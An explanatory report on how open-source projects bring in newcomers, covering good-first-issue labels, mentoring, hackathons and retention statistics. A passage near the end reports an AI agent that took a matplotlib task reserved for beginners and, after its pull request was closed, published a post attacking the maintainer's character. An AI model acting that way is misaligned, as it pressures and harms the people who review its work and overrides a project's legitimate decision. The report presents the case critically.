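# How open-source projects and AI safety groups bring in newcomers: first issues, mentored programs and hackathons

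## What stands between a newcomer and a first accepted contribution?

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, copy and change. Open-source projects produce web browsers, office suites and programming languages, and many rely on volunteers. Volunteers leave, so a project needs a steady supply of new ones. Attracting them is usually easier than keeping them. *Same Project, Different Start* (Ouf and Guizani, 2026) cites earlier research which found that about half of all contributors contribute only once.

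Open-source projects bring in newcomers mainly by labelling some tasks as suitable for beginners, running mentored programs that last weeks or months, and holding short events such as hackathons. Groups that work on AI safety (research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm) have borrowed all these methods, most visibly in weekend research sprints that anyone may join. How much the methods help depends on the obstacles a newcomer would otherwise face.

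### One small fix, from issue to merge

A newcomer might want to fix a free photo-sorting program that crashes whenever a photograph has no date. The repair might take perhaps four lines of code, but the newcomer could still face other obstacles. *A systematic literature review on the barriers faced by newcomers* (Steinmacher, Graciotto Silva and colleagues, 2014) identified 15 barriers in 20 earlier studies and sorted them into five groups: social interaction, previous knowledge, finding a way to start, documentation and technical hurdles.

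Mara begins in the issue tracker, the project's public list of bugs, requests and tasks. Each entry is an issue, and there may be hundreds. This is where *finding a way to start* can stop her. Projects tend to expect newcomers to choose their own work: in one project in the review, Freenet, members gave newcomers a specific technical task in only 16.7% of cases. Choosing is hard for an outsider. Steinmacher, Conte and Gerosa, in *Understanding and Supporting the Choice of an Appropriate Task to Start With*, interviewed 36 developers from 14 projects and heard about issues that were out of date, or that gave no hint of the skills required. One newcomer had to switch tasks twice, once because the task was too hard and once because somebody had already built the feature. Some projects mark suitable entries with the label "good first issue". For an issue without such a label, GitHub's *Contributing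 to open source* has a simple tip, which is to ask the maintainers first. (GitHub is a website that hosts projects' code; maintainers are the people with authority to review changes and accept them.)

Mara doesn't have permission to edit the project's code, so she makes a fork, which is her own copy on GitHub, and downloads it to her computer. She then has to install the other software the program needs and build the program, which means turning its code into something that runs. At this stage she faces both *technical hurdles* and poor *documentation*. A student in one of the reviewed studies called the compilation "a nightmare" because of all the other components it required, and students in the same study could not tell whether the project's diagrams matched the current version. If the instructions are two versions old, Mara may spend her weekend on error messages and give up without anyone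 in the project knowing she tried.

Only one of the review's 20 studies documented setup problems. Most relied on mailing lists and code archives, where a failed installation leaves no trace but an unanswered message is easy to count. As a result, social barriers lead the review's table, with 12 studies (its abstract gives 15). The balance changed when researchers asked people directly. *Social Barriers Faced by Newcomers Placing Their First Contribution* (Steinmacher, Conte and colleagues, 2015) added students' reports, a survey and interviews, and identified 58 barriers, of which only 13 were social. A longer list of technical barriers does not prove that they stop more people, but the counts in the earlier review are not a reliable ranking either.

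If the program runs, Mara creates a branch, a separate line of work inside her copy, and looks for where the crash happens. How long this takes depends on her *previous knowledge* of the programming language, how photographs store dates, and the project's conventions. The code matters too. One of the reviewed studies covered 450 projects and found fewer contributions from new developers where the code was more complex. Mara makes her change, saves it as a commit (a snapshot with a short description) and uploads it to her fork.

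She then opens a pull request, a proposal that the project take in her change. GitHub's *Contributing to a project* describes the steps up to this point and also calls for a rationale, since the owner has to decide whether the change is useful to everyone. A maintainer reads the proposal, comments and perhaps asks for a revision. Once satisfied, the maintainer merges it, and Mara's four lines become part of the program.

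*Social interaction* can stop a newcomer at any stage where she needs an answer, and she always needs one at review. A student in the 2015 study waited a week and wrote more than one email before anyone replied, and was "about to give up". The evidence on whether newcomers leave when nobody replies is mixed. In Freenet, the 29 people whose first message drew no reply never appeared on the developer list again. In the Hadoop project, newcomers without an answer dropped out no more often than those who got one. These findings are only correlations, and people who write clear, well-prepared questions probably get more replies and would probably have persisted anyway.

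### Three ways in

Labelled tasks make it easier to find a way to start, but they don't help with Mara's installation or the wait at the end. They also take more work than they appear to, because somebody who knows the code has to judge the difficulty, write the issue so that an outsider can follow it, keep it current and review the result. For a four-line repair, that may well take longer than the repair itself. Experts also misjudge what is easy. One newcomer to LibreOffice, an office suite, told Steinmacher and colleagues that only experienced members could solve some of the tasks labelled "easy".

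A mentored program gives each newcomer a named mentor and an agreed project, often with a stipend. Google Summer of Code and Outreachy are the best-known examples. A mentor can help with nearly everything on the list: choosing the task, fixing a broken installation, explaining unwritten habits and making sure that someone answers. But mentoring takes many hours of an expert's time for each newcomer, and projects are short of expert time. Both newcomers and experienced members told the interviewers that mentoring would help, but none said their projects currently did it, and one experienced developer said it would depend on colleagues having more time.

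Hackathons give newcomers help and company for a few days. Teams build or investigate something and present it, usually with organisers at hand to suggest topics and answer questions, so a newcomer doesn't have to wait a week for a reply. Experts spend their time on preparation, a few intense days and judging. A research sprint is a hackathon that produces a short research report, so no maintainer has to merge anything. Contribution drives such as Hacktoberfest reward people for making pull requests but assign no mentors. They motivate newcomers more than they remove barriers, and they leave maintainers with more pull requests to review.

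Lowering barriers does not always help the project. Steinmacher and colleagues note that some barriers work as filters, and they cite research on Wikipedia in which certain entry barriers led to better contributions later. *Software Solutions for Newcomers’ Onboarding in Software Projects* (2024), a review of tools for newcomers, found that many barriers remained unaddressed.

### Four outcomes that people run together

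Mara *finishes the task* when the program stops crashing on her own computer. She *has work accepted* when a maintainer merges it. The gap between these is wide: Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests*, counted 1,117 pull requests that newcomers had made for good first issues in popular projects, and maintainers had merged 53% of them. (A newcomer there is anyone making a first pull request to that particular project, so a veteran of other projects counts.)

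*Staying* is a separate outcome. Mara may have wanted only a working photo sorter, and got it. Steinmacher and colleagues point out that many newcomers never intend to contribute more than once, so leaving after one merge can be a complete success for both sides. *Producing work that others use* is separate too. Maintainers can merge a feature that nobody ever switches on, while people can still use a rejected pull request in someone else's fork. A program's completion rate therefore doesn't measure acceptance, retention or use. A research sprint that produces fifty reports has completed fifty tasks, but the reports may not yet have been accepted or used.

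### Measuring who stays

Volunteers rarely resign, so researchers need a rule for deciding when someone has left. Ouf and Guizani treated a contributor as gone after more than five consecutive months without recorded activity. They included only people with at least three commits, which excludes someone with a single commit, like Mara.

Suppose ten newcomers join the photo project in the same month, five through a mentored program and five on their own. Researchers measure how long each newcomer stays, but only up to month 12. The records run to month 18, which is long enough to tell whether someone who stopped contributing had left or only paused.

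| Newcomer | Route | Earlier open-source work | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Program | No | 2 months |
| Bea | Program | No | 4 months |
| Carl | Program | Yes | 8 months |
| Dina | Program | Yes | 10 months |
| Emil | Program | Yes | Still active at 12 |
| Fay | Alone | No | 1 month |
| Gus | Alone | No | 3 months |
| Hana | Alone | No | 3 months |
| Ivo | Alone | No | 5 months |
| Jo | Alone | Yes | Still active at 12 |

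*Median survival time* is the point by which half of a group has left. In a group of five, that is when the third person leaves, which is at 8 months for the program and 3 months for those who came alone. Emil and Jo are still active when the count stops, so statisticians call their stays censored. Survival analysis is the set of methods that can use censored stays without guessing when they will end. The medians here would be the same whether Emil stays one more month or ten more years, but an average would change.

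A *hazard ratio* compares how fast people leave. The program group has 4 departures in 36 months of combined activity (2 + 4 + 8 + 10 + 12), or 0.11 a month. The other group has 4 departures in 24 months, or 0.17 a month. The hazard ratio is 0.11 divided by 0.17, or about 0.67, which means that at any given moment, a program newcomer who is still active is about a third less likely to leave than one in the other group. Published studies mostly use a Cox model, which repeats the comparison at each departure. The rate of leaving can then rise or fall over time, as long as the ratio between the groups stays the same. A low ratio is good when the event is leaving, but some studies measure an event that projects want. *Do Good, Stay Longer* (Ouf, Mohamed and Guizani, 2026) measures how long newcomers took to become core contributors, meaning members of the smallest group that accounts for 80%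 of a project's commits, so a ratio above 1 is the better result in that study.

An *odds ratio* compares two groups on a yes-or-no result at a fixed date. At the end of month 6, three program newcomers are active and two have left, so their odds of being active are 1.5. Among those who came alone, one is active and four have left, so the odds are 0.25. The odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 0.25, or 6. This makes the difference sound larger than it is, since the share still active is only three times as high, at 60% against 20%. When the result is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the shares. Ouf and Guizani, for example, report an odds ratio of 1.31 for 12.1% against 9.6%, and the first percentage is 1.26 times the second.

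If the cut-off moves to month 12, each group has one active member and the odds ratio falls from 6 to 1, even though the people are the same. The rule for deciding when someone has left matters just as much. If Hana, silent since month 3, sends one more fix in month 7, she still left in month 3 under a three-month rule. Under the five-month rule, her four-month gap does not count as leaving, so her stay runs to month 7 and the odds ratio at month 6 drops from 6 to 2.25. That one fix from one person can change the result this much is a reason to distrust small samples. The date from which the months are counted matters too. A three-month program with a stipend gives people a reason to stay active for three months, so a count from the first day treats the length of the program as retention.

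### Who joined, and what the program did

The program shows no advantage at month 6 once newcomers are compared with others of similar experience. Three of its five newcomers are still active, against one of the five who came alone, but these four are the only ones who had worked on open-source projects before. None of the six beginners is still active, and they left at the same rate in both groups, one departure for every three months of activity.

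The gap in this example is a *selection effect*, meaning that it comes from who joined. The *counterfactual effect* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened to the same people without the program, and here it could easily be zero. Organisers can produce such a gap just by choosing the strongest applicants, even if they act honestly. A program that sought out beginners would have the opposite problem and look worse than it was. Choosing among suitable applicants by lottery would solve this, because chance would spread experience and motivation across both groups. Without a lottery, researchers compare people with similar recorded traits, which cannot account for traits nobody recorded. Ouf and Guizani paired each newcomer from an event with a similar newcomer from the same project, and they acknowledge that the pairing cannot remove differences in motivation or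 prior experience.

English Wikipedia assigns every new account a volunteer mentor, but about a quarter of the questions newcomers send never get a reply. In *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship*, Zhou, Chen and Budak (2026) studied the first questions of 34,073 newcomers. Those who got a reply were 4.6 percentage points more likely to edit an article in the following 14 days. The difference shrank to 1.8 points when the researchers compared newcomers who were similar on 164 characteristics recorded before the question, so more than half of the apparent benefit came from existing differences between those who got replies and those who didn't.

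Even the 1.8-point estimate depends on when the researchers start counting edits. A person who never gets a reply has no reply date to count from, and newcomers edit most in the hours right after asking. When Zhou and colleagues started the count for unanswered newcomers at the time of the question, a reply appeared to reduce editing by 8.1 points. When they started it 19 hours later, a reply appeared to add 3.7. Their main estimate gives each unanswered newcomer a delay drawn at random from the real ones, which seems the fairest choice. Counting both groups from the question gives a gain of 0.9 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. Replies most likely have a small benefit, but it varied among newcomers. Those who asked specific how-to questions gained 2.4 points from a reply, while the researchers detected no benefit among the 4,528 who did not know what to work on.

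## Do good-first-issue labels lead to accepted contributions?

The "good first issue" label is meant for newcomers who don't know what to work on. It leads to some accepted contributions, but fewer than its popularity suggests. In a sample of very popular GitHub projects, at most about 18% of labelled issues led to a merged contribution from a newcomer between 2021 and 2025, and maintainers merged a shrinking share of newcomers' contributions.

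### From "low hanging fruit" to a GitHub default

Projects marked easy tasks long before there was a standard label. Droettboom (2015), in *New Programmer Looking for Places to Help*, recommended the issues labelled "low hanging fruit" to a new programmer who had written to the mailing list of matplotlib, a Python charting library. Other projects used "starter" or "easy bug fix", so newcomers had to learn each project's label before they could search for easy tasks.

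In November 2017 a developer, iteles (2017), noticed that GitHub had added "good first issue" to the default labels for new projects, and asked colleagues whether to replace their own "starter" label with it. GitHub also announced that it would help first-time contributors find issues labelled "good first issue" or "help wanted". Daniel Martí, writing to other developers of the Go programming language, saw this as a reason to tidy up Go's labels. Go already had a "HelpWanted" label, but according to the project's own documentation, people used it haphazardly.

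GitHub began recommending labelled issues to newcomers in May 2019. *How we built the good first issues feature* (2020) explains that staff first compiled about 300 label names that meant either "easy" or "documentation". Only about 40% of the projects GitHub wanted to recommend had issues with these labels. In December 2019, GitHub added a machine-learning model, which raised the share of projects with issues to recommend to about 70%. GitHub trained the model on labelled issues, issues closed by someone's first pull request to the project, and issues fixed by changing only a few lines of one file. The model uses only the title and description, so it can rate an issue as soon as someone opens it. Issues labelled by maintainers generally rank above those found only by the model, and older issues rank lower.

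According to Gazit's *Browse good first issues to start contributing to open source*, newcomers can see these recommendations on GitHub's page for a topic such as machine learning, on a page of beginner issues for each project, and on a personal page based on their past activity. GitHub still uses an algorithm to pick approachable issues, and according to its *Encouraging helpful contributions to your project with labels*, adding the label makes an issue more likely to appear.

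### What a usable first issue contains

A good-first-issue label only means that a maintainer thinks the task is easy. Whether it is easy depends largely on what the maintainer has written in the issue. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source software for running large online services, sets a demanding standard that a newcomer should be able to submit an acceptable pull request without asking for help. CNCF's *Issue Labels for New Contributors* therefore asks maintainers to explain the solution, link to the relevant code and to a similar change, and make sure there is a test that the newcomer can copy. The task also shouldn't be urgent, or the maintainers will end up doing it themselves. The template from LF Decentralized Trust Labs adds that the issue's writer must not assume any knowledge of the project's code.

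Mara's photo-sorting program shows the difference. A user might report the crash like this:

> Crashes with some photos
>
> The program sometimes crashes when I import old pictures. Please fix!

A maintainer could put the label on this report in two seconds, but Mara would have to find out which photos cause the crash, where in the code it happens and what the program should do instead. The last of these isn't even a programming question. Somebody has to decide whether a photo without a date belongs in a separate folder or whether the program should guess a date, and a newcomer has no authority to decide that. A usable version might read:

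> **Import crashes when a photo has no date**
>
> The program files each photo under the year it was taken, and it crashes when it looks up the year for a photo with no date. You can see the crash by building the program with the setup guide and importing `samples/no-date.jpg`. The program should put the photo in a folder called "Undated" and carry on with the next one. The fix shouldn't use the file's creation date, which misfiled scanned pictures when we tried it. The code to change is `folder_for_date` in `sorting.py`, and you can follow the pattern of `folder_for_place`, just below it, which already handles photos with no location. For the test, you can copy `test_photo_without_place` and use the same sample photo. You need basic Python but no knowledge of photo formats. Priya will review your pull request.

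Mara can now spend her time on the four lines of code. She will also know when she has finished, because she has a sample photo to try and a test to run.

CNCF's guide says that describing a simple issue this fully can take as long as fixing it. It suggests a second label for issues that might suit newcomers, so that maintainers can mark an issue when they notice it and add the details later. It also recommends that reviewers guide the newcomer through the review and then suggest a slightly harder task. Preparing a first issue this well is therefore an inefficient way to fix a small bug, and only makes sense as a way to develop a new contributor.

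### Who actually did the labelled tasks

Early research found that much of this effort went to people who didn't need it. *A first look at good first issues on GitHub* (Tan, Zhou and Sun, 2020) examined 9,368 labelled issues from 816 popular projects and surveyed newcomers and project members by email. Use of the label had grown over the previous decade, but almost half of the issues were not solved by newcomers. *Recommending Good First Issues in GitHub OSS Projects* (Xiao, He and colleagues, 2022) quotes the exact share as 40.9%, and adds that 31.2% of newcomers in the same study failed to solve a good first issue even after several attempts. Labelled issues also took more days to solve than ordinary ones, though this doesn't necessarily mean they were hard, since maintainers are supposed to choose tasks that can wait.

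Alderliesten and Zaidman, in *An Initial Exploration of the “Good First Issue” Label for Newcomer Developers* (2021), checked 858 labelled issues by hand. People new to the project had completed 279 of them, and existing contributors had completed 340, more than half of the finished tasks. The researchers found no pull request for the other 239. Existing contributors may have been clearing up issues that no newcomer wanted, or taking easy work before a newcomer could get to it, but the counts don't show which.

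Alderliesten and Zaidman also compared what maintainers offered with what newcomers did first. Bug fixes made up 29.2% of the labelled tasks but 21.3% of first contributions, while documentation made up 18.5% of labelled tasks but 35.1% of first contributions. This is weaker evidence for labelling more documentation tasks than it seems, because the first contributions were commits already in the project, so they reflect what maintainers accepted as well as what newcomers tried. And when the researchers asked developers directly, 37% chose bug fixes and 20% chose documentation, although only 22 people answered.

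The researchers considered a more basic complaint the most important. Developers said they join a project because they have already found a problem they want fixed, not because they want to contribute something. Mara, for example, wants her own crash fixed, so a list of other people's easy bugs is of little use to her.

### Can software choose the issues?

If labelled issues are scarce and maintainers misjudge them, a program might be better at identifying good first issues. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Predicting Good First Issues*, trained models on 74,780 issues from ten projects, about 2% of which maintainers had labelled as good first issues. The models used 79 features, such as the readability of the description and the complexity of the code involved. Their median AUC was 0.88, where AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen good first issue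 above a randomly chosen other issue (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A maintainer who read only the top-scoring 5% of issues would find a median of 42% of the good first issues.

These models learned to reproduce maintainers' labels, including the bad ones. Xiao and colleagues tried to avoid this by training their system, RecGFI, on whether newcomers had resolved each of 53,510 issues from 100 projects. They defined a newcomer as anyone with no more than a set number of commits in the project, and tried several limits. RecGFI reached an AUC of up to 0.80 when assessing issues at their creation and up to 0.85 just before someone started work on them, when comments and labels had added information.

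They then sent 60 unlabelled issues to maintainers and got 33 answers. Maintainers agreed that 16 were good first issues and labelled them, and rejected the other 17. By the time the researchers wrote up the trial, newcomers had solved three of the labelled issues and two of the rejected ones. The sample is too small for a firm conclusion, but it gives no sign that maintainers' approval, or the label that came with it, made newcomers much more likely to solve an issue.

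*GFI-Bot* (2022) describes a tool that finds likely good first issues and labels them automatically. This produces more labels, but it doesn't provide the sample photo, the similar function or the decision about undated pictures. A current language model could probably draft most of that from the code, but someone on the project would still have to decide what the program should do.

### Eighteen in a hundred

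The most informative recent evidence comes from Hoshikawa and colleagues, who followed popular GitHub projects from July 2021 to June 2025. They took the 50 projects with the most stars (GitHub's version of a "like") among those that received at least 50 pull requests every year, then removed tutorials, lists and projects without an issue tracker, which left 37. Seven of these never used the good-first-issue label. The other 30 had 3,300 labelled issues, out of 406,826 issues in the whole sample.

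Newcomers made pull requests for 891 of the 3,300 issues, or 27%. Sometimes several people tried the same issue, so there were 1,117 pull requests in total. Maintainers merged 53% of those, or about 592. If each merged pull request resolved a different issue, 17.9% of the issues ended in a merged contribution from a newcomer. The real share is lower if maintainers merged two pull requests for the same issue. It could be somewhat higher if newcomers fixed issues without using the standard phrase that links a pull request to an issue, because the researchers could not count those fixes.

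So out of 100 labelled issues, about 73 drew no pull request from a newcomer, at least 9 drew one or more but had none merged, and at most 18 had one merged. Existing contributors may have fixed many of the issues that newcomers didn't.

The results got worse over the four years. For each type of task, the table shows the share of issues with the label, the share of labelled issues that drew a newcomer's pull request, and the share of those pull requests that maintainers merged. Each year runs from July to June.

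| | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues with the label | 0.92% | 0.87% | 0.88% | 0.57% |
| Labelled issues with a newcomer's pull request | 25.1% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 27.7% |
| Merged: bug fixes | 64.5% | 83.5% | 71.9% | 45.9% |
| Merged: features | 53.7% | 54.8% | 53.3% | 55.6% |
| Merged: documentation | 68.4% | 65.2% | 42.4% | 47.7% |
| Merged: other tasks | 57.1% | 46.4% | 33.3% | 28.6% |

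Across all types, the merge rate fell from 61.9% in 2022–23 to 48.5% and then to 42.2% in the final year. Part of the last drop may be temporary, because 27 pull requests from that year were still open when the researchers collected their data. Merging all 27 would raise the year's rate to 52.8%, but that seems unlikely, since the researchers waited five months before collecting the data and 95% of merges happen within about 80 days.

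A change in the kind of work newcomers did explains little of the decline in the merge rate. Bug fixes, which maintainers merge most often, became less common. But the overall rate fell by about 20 percentage points, and the 2024–25 mix of tasks would have lowered it by only about 3 if maintainers had still merged each type of task at its 2022–23 rate.

The share of issues labelled as good first issues fell later and more abruptly than the merge rate. Maintainers labelled 0.91% of issues on average until January 2024 and 0.63% afterwards. Slow labelling can't explain this, because the decline remained after the researchers corrected for the usual delay. Of the 30 projects that used labels, seven showed a clear decline, two an increase and 21 no clear trend. A project's age, size and programming language did not predict which group it fell into.

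Conclusions about trends depend on the method, though. *Examining Changes in Good First Issue Practice and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2025), an earlier version of the study, split the same four years at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and compared the two periods. It found that the share of labelled issues that newcomers took up rose from 27.5% to 32.2%, and that about half of the projects were labelling less. The later version found no trend in the share taken up.

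The earlier version also reports that newcomers made 43,906 pull requests to these projects in the four years, so the 1,117 for labelled issues were only about 1 in 40.

None of this measures the effect of the label. Maintainers put it on tasks they expect to be easy, which would raise the merge rate, but newcomers who look for labelled tasks may be less experienced than those who arrive with a fix, which would lower it. A project could measure the label's effect by preparing twice as many issues as it needs and labelling half of them at random. Without such an experiment, 18 in 100 only describes what happens to labelled issues, and some of the 18 newcomers might well have contributed without the label.

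### Did AI-written submissions cause the decline?

The timing points to AI as a possible cause. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and from January 2023 the descriptions in newcomers' pull requests became markedly longer, which is consistent with people using AI to write them. Hoshikawa and colleagues also looked at the seven projects whose labelling had declined. The video downloader yt-dlp introduced protections against spam in August 2024 and then used the label much less. Godot, a tool for making video games, labelled no good first issues for 17 months. During that time it changed its contribution rules to reduce spam, and it resumed labelling only afterwards. But Next.js, a tool for building websites, labelled less without any visible change to its rules. The researchers rightly call the link to AI anecdotal.

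The paper's data only partly fit the explanation that AI tools flooded beginner tasks with bad code. That should have produced many more pull requests, but newcomers made roughly 250 to 300 a year throughout. There were fewer labelled issues by the end, so more people may have been competing for each one. Maintainers normally merge only one of several competing fixes, so more competition would lower the merge rate even if all the code were good. The merge rate for features held steady, but this is weak evidence because there were only 28 to 41 such pull requests a year. Merged and unmerged pull requests were also similar in size and description length. AI-written submissions probably account for some of the decline, but overworked reviewers or stricter standards could account for just as much.

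AI use in pull requests is hard to measure. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (Li, Chase and colleagues, 2026) counted pull requests from January to September 2026 that included a line crediting an AI tool. The median project had such a line in 4.56% of its pull requests in a comparison group of established scientific Python projects, and in 0.43% in quantum computing. Actual use is almost certainly much higher, since 715 of 917 people surveyed by the same researchers said they used AI for quantum computing tasks. The count also missed anyone who mentioned AI in an ordinary sentence, and it covered all pull requests, not only those for beginner tasks.

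A clearer change happened at curl, a widely used data-transfer program that paid people for reporting security flaws. Li and colleagues report that the share of valid reports fell from above 15% to below 5%, and that curl stopped paying in January 2026. Its maintainer blamed both AI-generated reports and worse reports from humans. Cash rewards attract people whom a good first issue would not, so these percentages don't apply to good first issues, but the burden on reviewers does, and it matters particularly for newcomers. Organisers of community events also reported that unverified AI contributions had shifted maintainers' time from mentoring to reviewing.

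### An agent takes a task meant for a beginner

In February 2026 this became a public dispute at matplotlib. A maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, had found a way to make some of the library's code slightly faster and left the change for a newcomer, writing it up as a good first issue. As Willison (2026) recounts, the GitHub account crabby-rathbun then opened a pull request for it. The account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets agents act online with little supervision.

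A blog post under the agent's name, Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), describes a script that replaced all 52 uses of one function across 20 files. The project's automatic tests failed almost at once because the replacement handled some kinds of data differently. Shambaugh closed the pull request. Matplotlib already required a human who could show an understanding of any new code, a rule it had adopted because of a surge in poor AI-assisted contributions. The agent then published a post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity, for which it later apologised. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh treats the personal attack as the more serious matter, but his reason for refusing the code is more important for beginner tasks.

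Shambaugh gives the reason in a follow-up post. Describing the problem, explaining the solution and measuring the speed took him longer than making the change would have. He did it so that a newcomer could learn by working on a real problem with little at stake, and he considered that effort "wasted on ephemeral AI agents".

In a hypothetical case, a maintainer could fix a bug in 30 minutes but instead spends 45 minutes writing it up and another 30 reviewing a newcomer's attempt, for a total of 75. The extra 45 minutes give a newcomer a first experience of the project and may bring it a future colleague, though whether newcomers do come back is a separate question. If an agent makes the fix, the maintainer still spends 75 minutes, but the project gets only the fix and has one task fewer to offer a person. Better agents would not change this, because a maintainer with access to a good one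 could skip the write-up and have it fix the bug directly.

LLVM, a large collection of tools for building programming languages, had reached the same conclusion two months earlier, in December 2025. *Forbid AI use for "good first issue" issues* (Baeder, 2025) added a ban to the project's rules, on the grounds that these tasks exist to help newcomers learn the code. The next day, *Add note about AI tools in good-first-issue text* (Baranov, 2025) proposed repeating the ban in the note that introduces each such issue. LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy* otherwise lets contributors use any tool as long as they review the result themselves and can answer questions about it.

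### Objections to keeping tasks for humans

The agent objected that projects should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. This is a good principle for an urgent security fix, because users need the repair regardless of its source. It has much less force for a task that maintainers have deliberately left undone to give newcomers practice.

A reader of Shambaugh's blog raised a better objection, which was that a human newcomer would have wasted the effort too. Matplotlib's maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine, so they would not have merged the change from anyone. Another reader replied that a human would at least have learned from the feedback. That is true, but the issue was still unsuitable for a beginner in the way Tan and colleagues had described six years earlier, and keeping agents away from it would not have changed that.

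If 73 in 100 labelled issues never draw a pull request from a newcomer, then reserving them for newcomers leaves many bugs unfixed without teaching anyone. Projects could reserve each issue for a few months and then let anybody fix it, with or without AI. That would protect most of the opportunity for newcomers, though somebody would have to keep track of the dates.

The hardest cases are newcomers who use AI themselves. Someone like Mara might ask a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar function and then write the four lines on her own. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* allows this. Contributors may use AI to understand the code or get ideas for a solution, but not to solve something they couldn't solve without it. Maintainers close AI-generated pull requests for good first issues. LLVM forbids using AI tools to fix these issues at all. Matplotlib's rule seems better for a project that wants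 people to learn, but it is harder to enforce because maintainers see only the code, not how the newcomer arrived at it.

A pull request from a stranger is also much weaker evidence of interest than it used to be. According to LLVM's policy, maintainers used to review almost any change because the work of preparing one suggested that its author might stay. An AI tool can now produce a plausible change in minutes. GitHub has started to give projects more control over such submissions. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) cites its announcements of settings for access to pull requests in February 2026 and, in June, a limit on open pull requests from users who lack permission to edit a project's code. Newcomers also lack that permission, so the limit applies to them as well as to careless AI agents.

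## What about a first issue makes a newcomer come back?

A maintainer who spends 75 minutes preparing and reviewing a 30-minute fix gets that time back only if the newcomer returns. Projects need some newcomers to return because core teams leave. Ouf and Guizani cite research in which 89% of projects lost their core team at least once. Newcomers seem more likely to come back when maintainers join the discussion of their first issue before the newcomer submits a fix, though the effect is probably modest. On labelled issues, newcomers whom experts helped were less likely to come back, most likely because weaker newcomers need more help.

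### About half return, but far fewer keep going

*The First Issue Matters* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers 45,865 first issues from 777 GitHub projects. A first issue is the first one a person resolved in a project, whether or not it had a beginner label, so everyone in the data had already succeeded once. The paper counts people as retained if they later made a minimum number of commits or pull requests to the same project, and it uses several different minimums.

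| Later contributions required | Newcomers retained | Share of all 45,865 | AUC of the prediction model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 21,845 | 47.6% | 0.650 |
| At least 2 | 16,576 | 36.1% | 0.681 |
| At least 4 | 9,977 | 21.8% | 0.726 |
| At least 6 | 7,432 | 16.2% | 0.752 |
| At least 8 | 6,121 | 13.3% | 0.766 |
| At least 10 | 5,257 | 11.5% | 0.771 |

The other 24,020 newcomers never contributed again. Two projects whose newcomers behaved identically could truthfully report very different retention, nearly half at one and one in nine at the other, by using different minimums. The rule also counts contributions rather than months. Someone who sends ten small fixes in two weeks and then leaves counts as retained in every row, but someone who comes back once a year for three years doesn't count when the minimum is four.

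### Discussion predicts return better than the issue's text

Hao and colleagues first trained a model to predict which newcomers would come back, using only what was visible before the newcomer opened a pull request: the issue's text and labels, the comments on it, the past activity of the person who reported it, and the project's history. When coming back meant making at least one later contribution, the model's AUC was 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. When it meant making at least ten, the AUC rose to 0.77, but part of that improvement comes from how the study chose its groups. It compared newcomers who met the minimum with the 24,020 who never returned, and left out everyone in between. With a minimum of ten, that excluded 16,588 people with one to nine later contributions, who are presumably the hardest to classify.

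The researchers then calculated how much each piece of information affected the predictions. Comments by project members, other activity on the issue and the reporter's past activity had the most effect, while the length and readability of the text had almost none.

This finding is compatible with the advice to write first issues carefully. Readability formulas measure things like sentence length and difficult words, so they could give the two versions of Mara's issue similar scores, although only one names the function to change. Everyone in the data had also finished the task, so the analysis cannot show whether clearer writing helps people finish.

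### From prediction to cause

A good predictor may only identify people or projects that would have done well anyway, so Hao and colleagues ran a second analysis. For example, they took the number of comments from maintainers as the *treatment*, the feature whose effect they want to estimate, and whether the newcomer stayed as the outcome.

*Confounders* are factors that affect both which issue a newcomer picks and whether they stay. For example, an experienced programmer may prefer issues that maintainers are already discussing, and may also be more likely to stay. The researchers recorded the age of each newcomer's GitHub account, their recent activity, their past contributions and how many projects they owned. They also accounted for the issue's content, its reporter and the project.

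If the treatment were a simple yes or no, they could estimate each newcomer's chance of getting it and compare people with equal chances. Comments come in any number, so they used a *generalized propensity score*, which measures how usual the actual number was for that kind of issue and newcomer. They predicted the number from the confounders, on a logarithmic scale so that a second comment counts for more than a twentieth. The score is the height of a bell curve around that prediction:

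$$R = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(\log(T+1)-m)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here *T* is the actual number of comments, *m* is the prediction on the logarithmic scale and *σ* is the prediction's typical error. Suppose the confounders predict two maintainer comments for Mara's issue, but it has six. With a *σ* of 0.6, her score is 0.25, compared with 0.66 if the issue had received two comments.

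Next, the researchers fitted an equation that predicts retention from the treatment, the score and the squares of both. They used it to calculate what average retention would be if every issue in the data had one maintainer comment, then two, then three, recomputing the scores each time. Plotting these averages gives a *dose-response curve*. They repeated the analysis with minimums of one, two, four and six later contributions.

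They also found that weighting the data by the scores removed nearly all correlation between the treatment and the recorded confounders, except when the treatment was a project's age or popularity, so they reported no causal estimates for those two.

### What seems to help

Retention rose with the number of maintainer comments across almost the whole range. Hao and colleagues suggest that these comments reassure newcomers that the task is worth doing and that somebody will review the result. If Priya confirms on the issue that undated photos belong in their own folder, Mara knows that her weekend's work won't be wasted.

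Retention follows a less simple pattern with the total number of comments. It was lowest for issues with one to three comments, rose between about five and 15, and fell beyond that. A few comments may raise a problem without settling it, while a very long discussion often means that people disagree about the solution. The exact numbers are not very reliable, though, because the positions of the dip and the peak depend partly on the choice of equation. The equation includes the number of comments only up to its square, which allows a single bend, so the second bend has to come from the terms for the score.

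Discussions that software rated as neutral did better than those it rated as very warm or very hostile. A neutral comment such as "this also happens with scanned pictures" tends to contain more information than "great idea, thanks!" The result is no reason to be cold to newcomers, though. When Tan, Chen and colleagues asked developers which kinds of help mattered, in *Is It Enough to Recommend Tasks to Newcomers?* (2023), the 11 newcomers who answered typically rated a warm welcome "very important".

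Issues written by moderately experienced contributors kept more newcomers than issues written by beginners or veterans. Beginners may not know enough to describe a task properly, and veterans may leave out things they no longer notice, such as a broken step in the setup guide that someone who joined last year still remembers.

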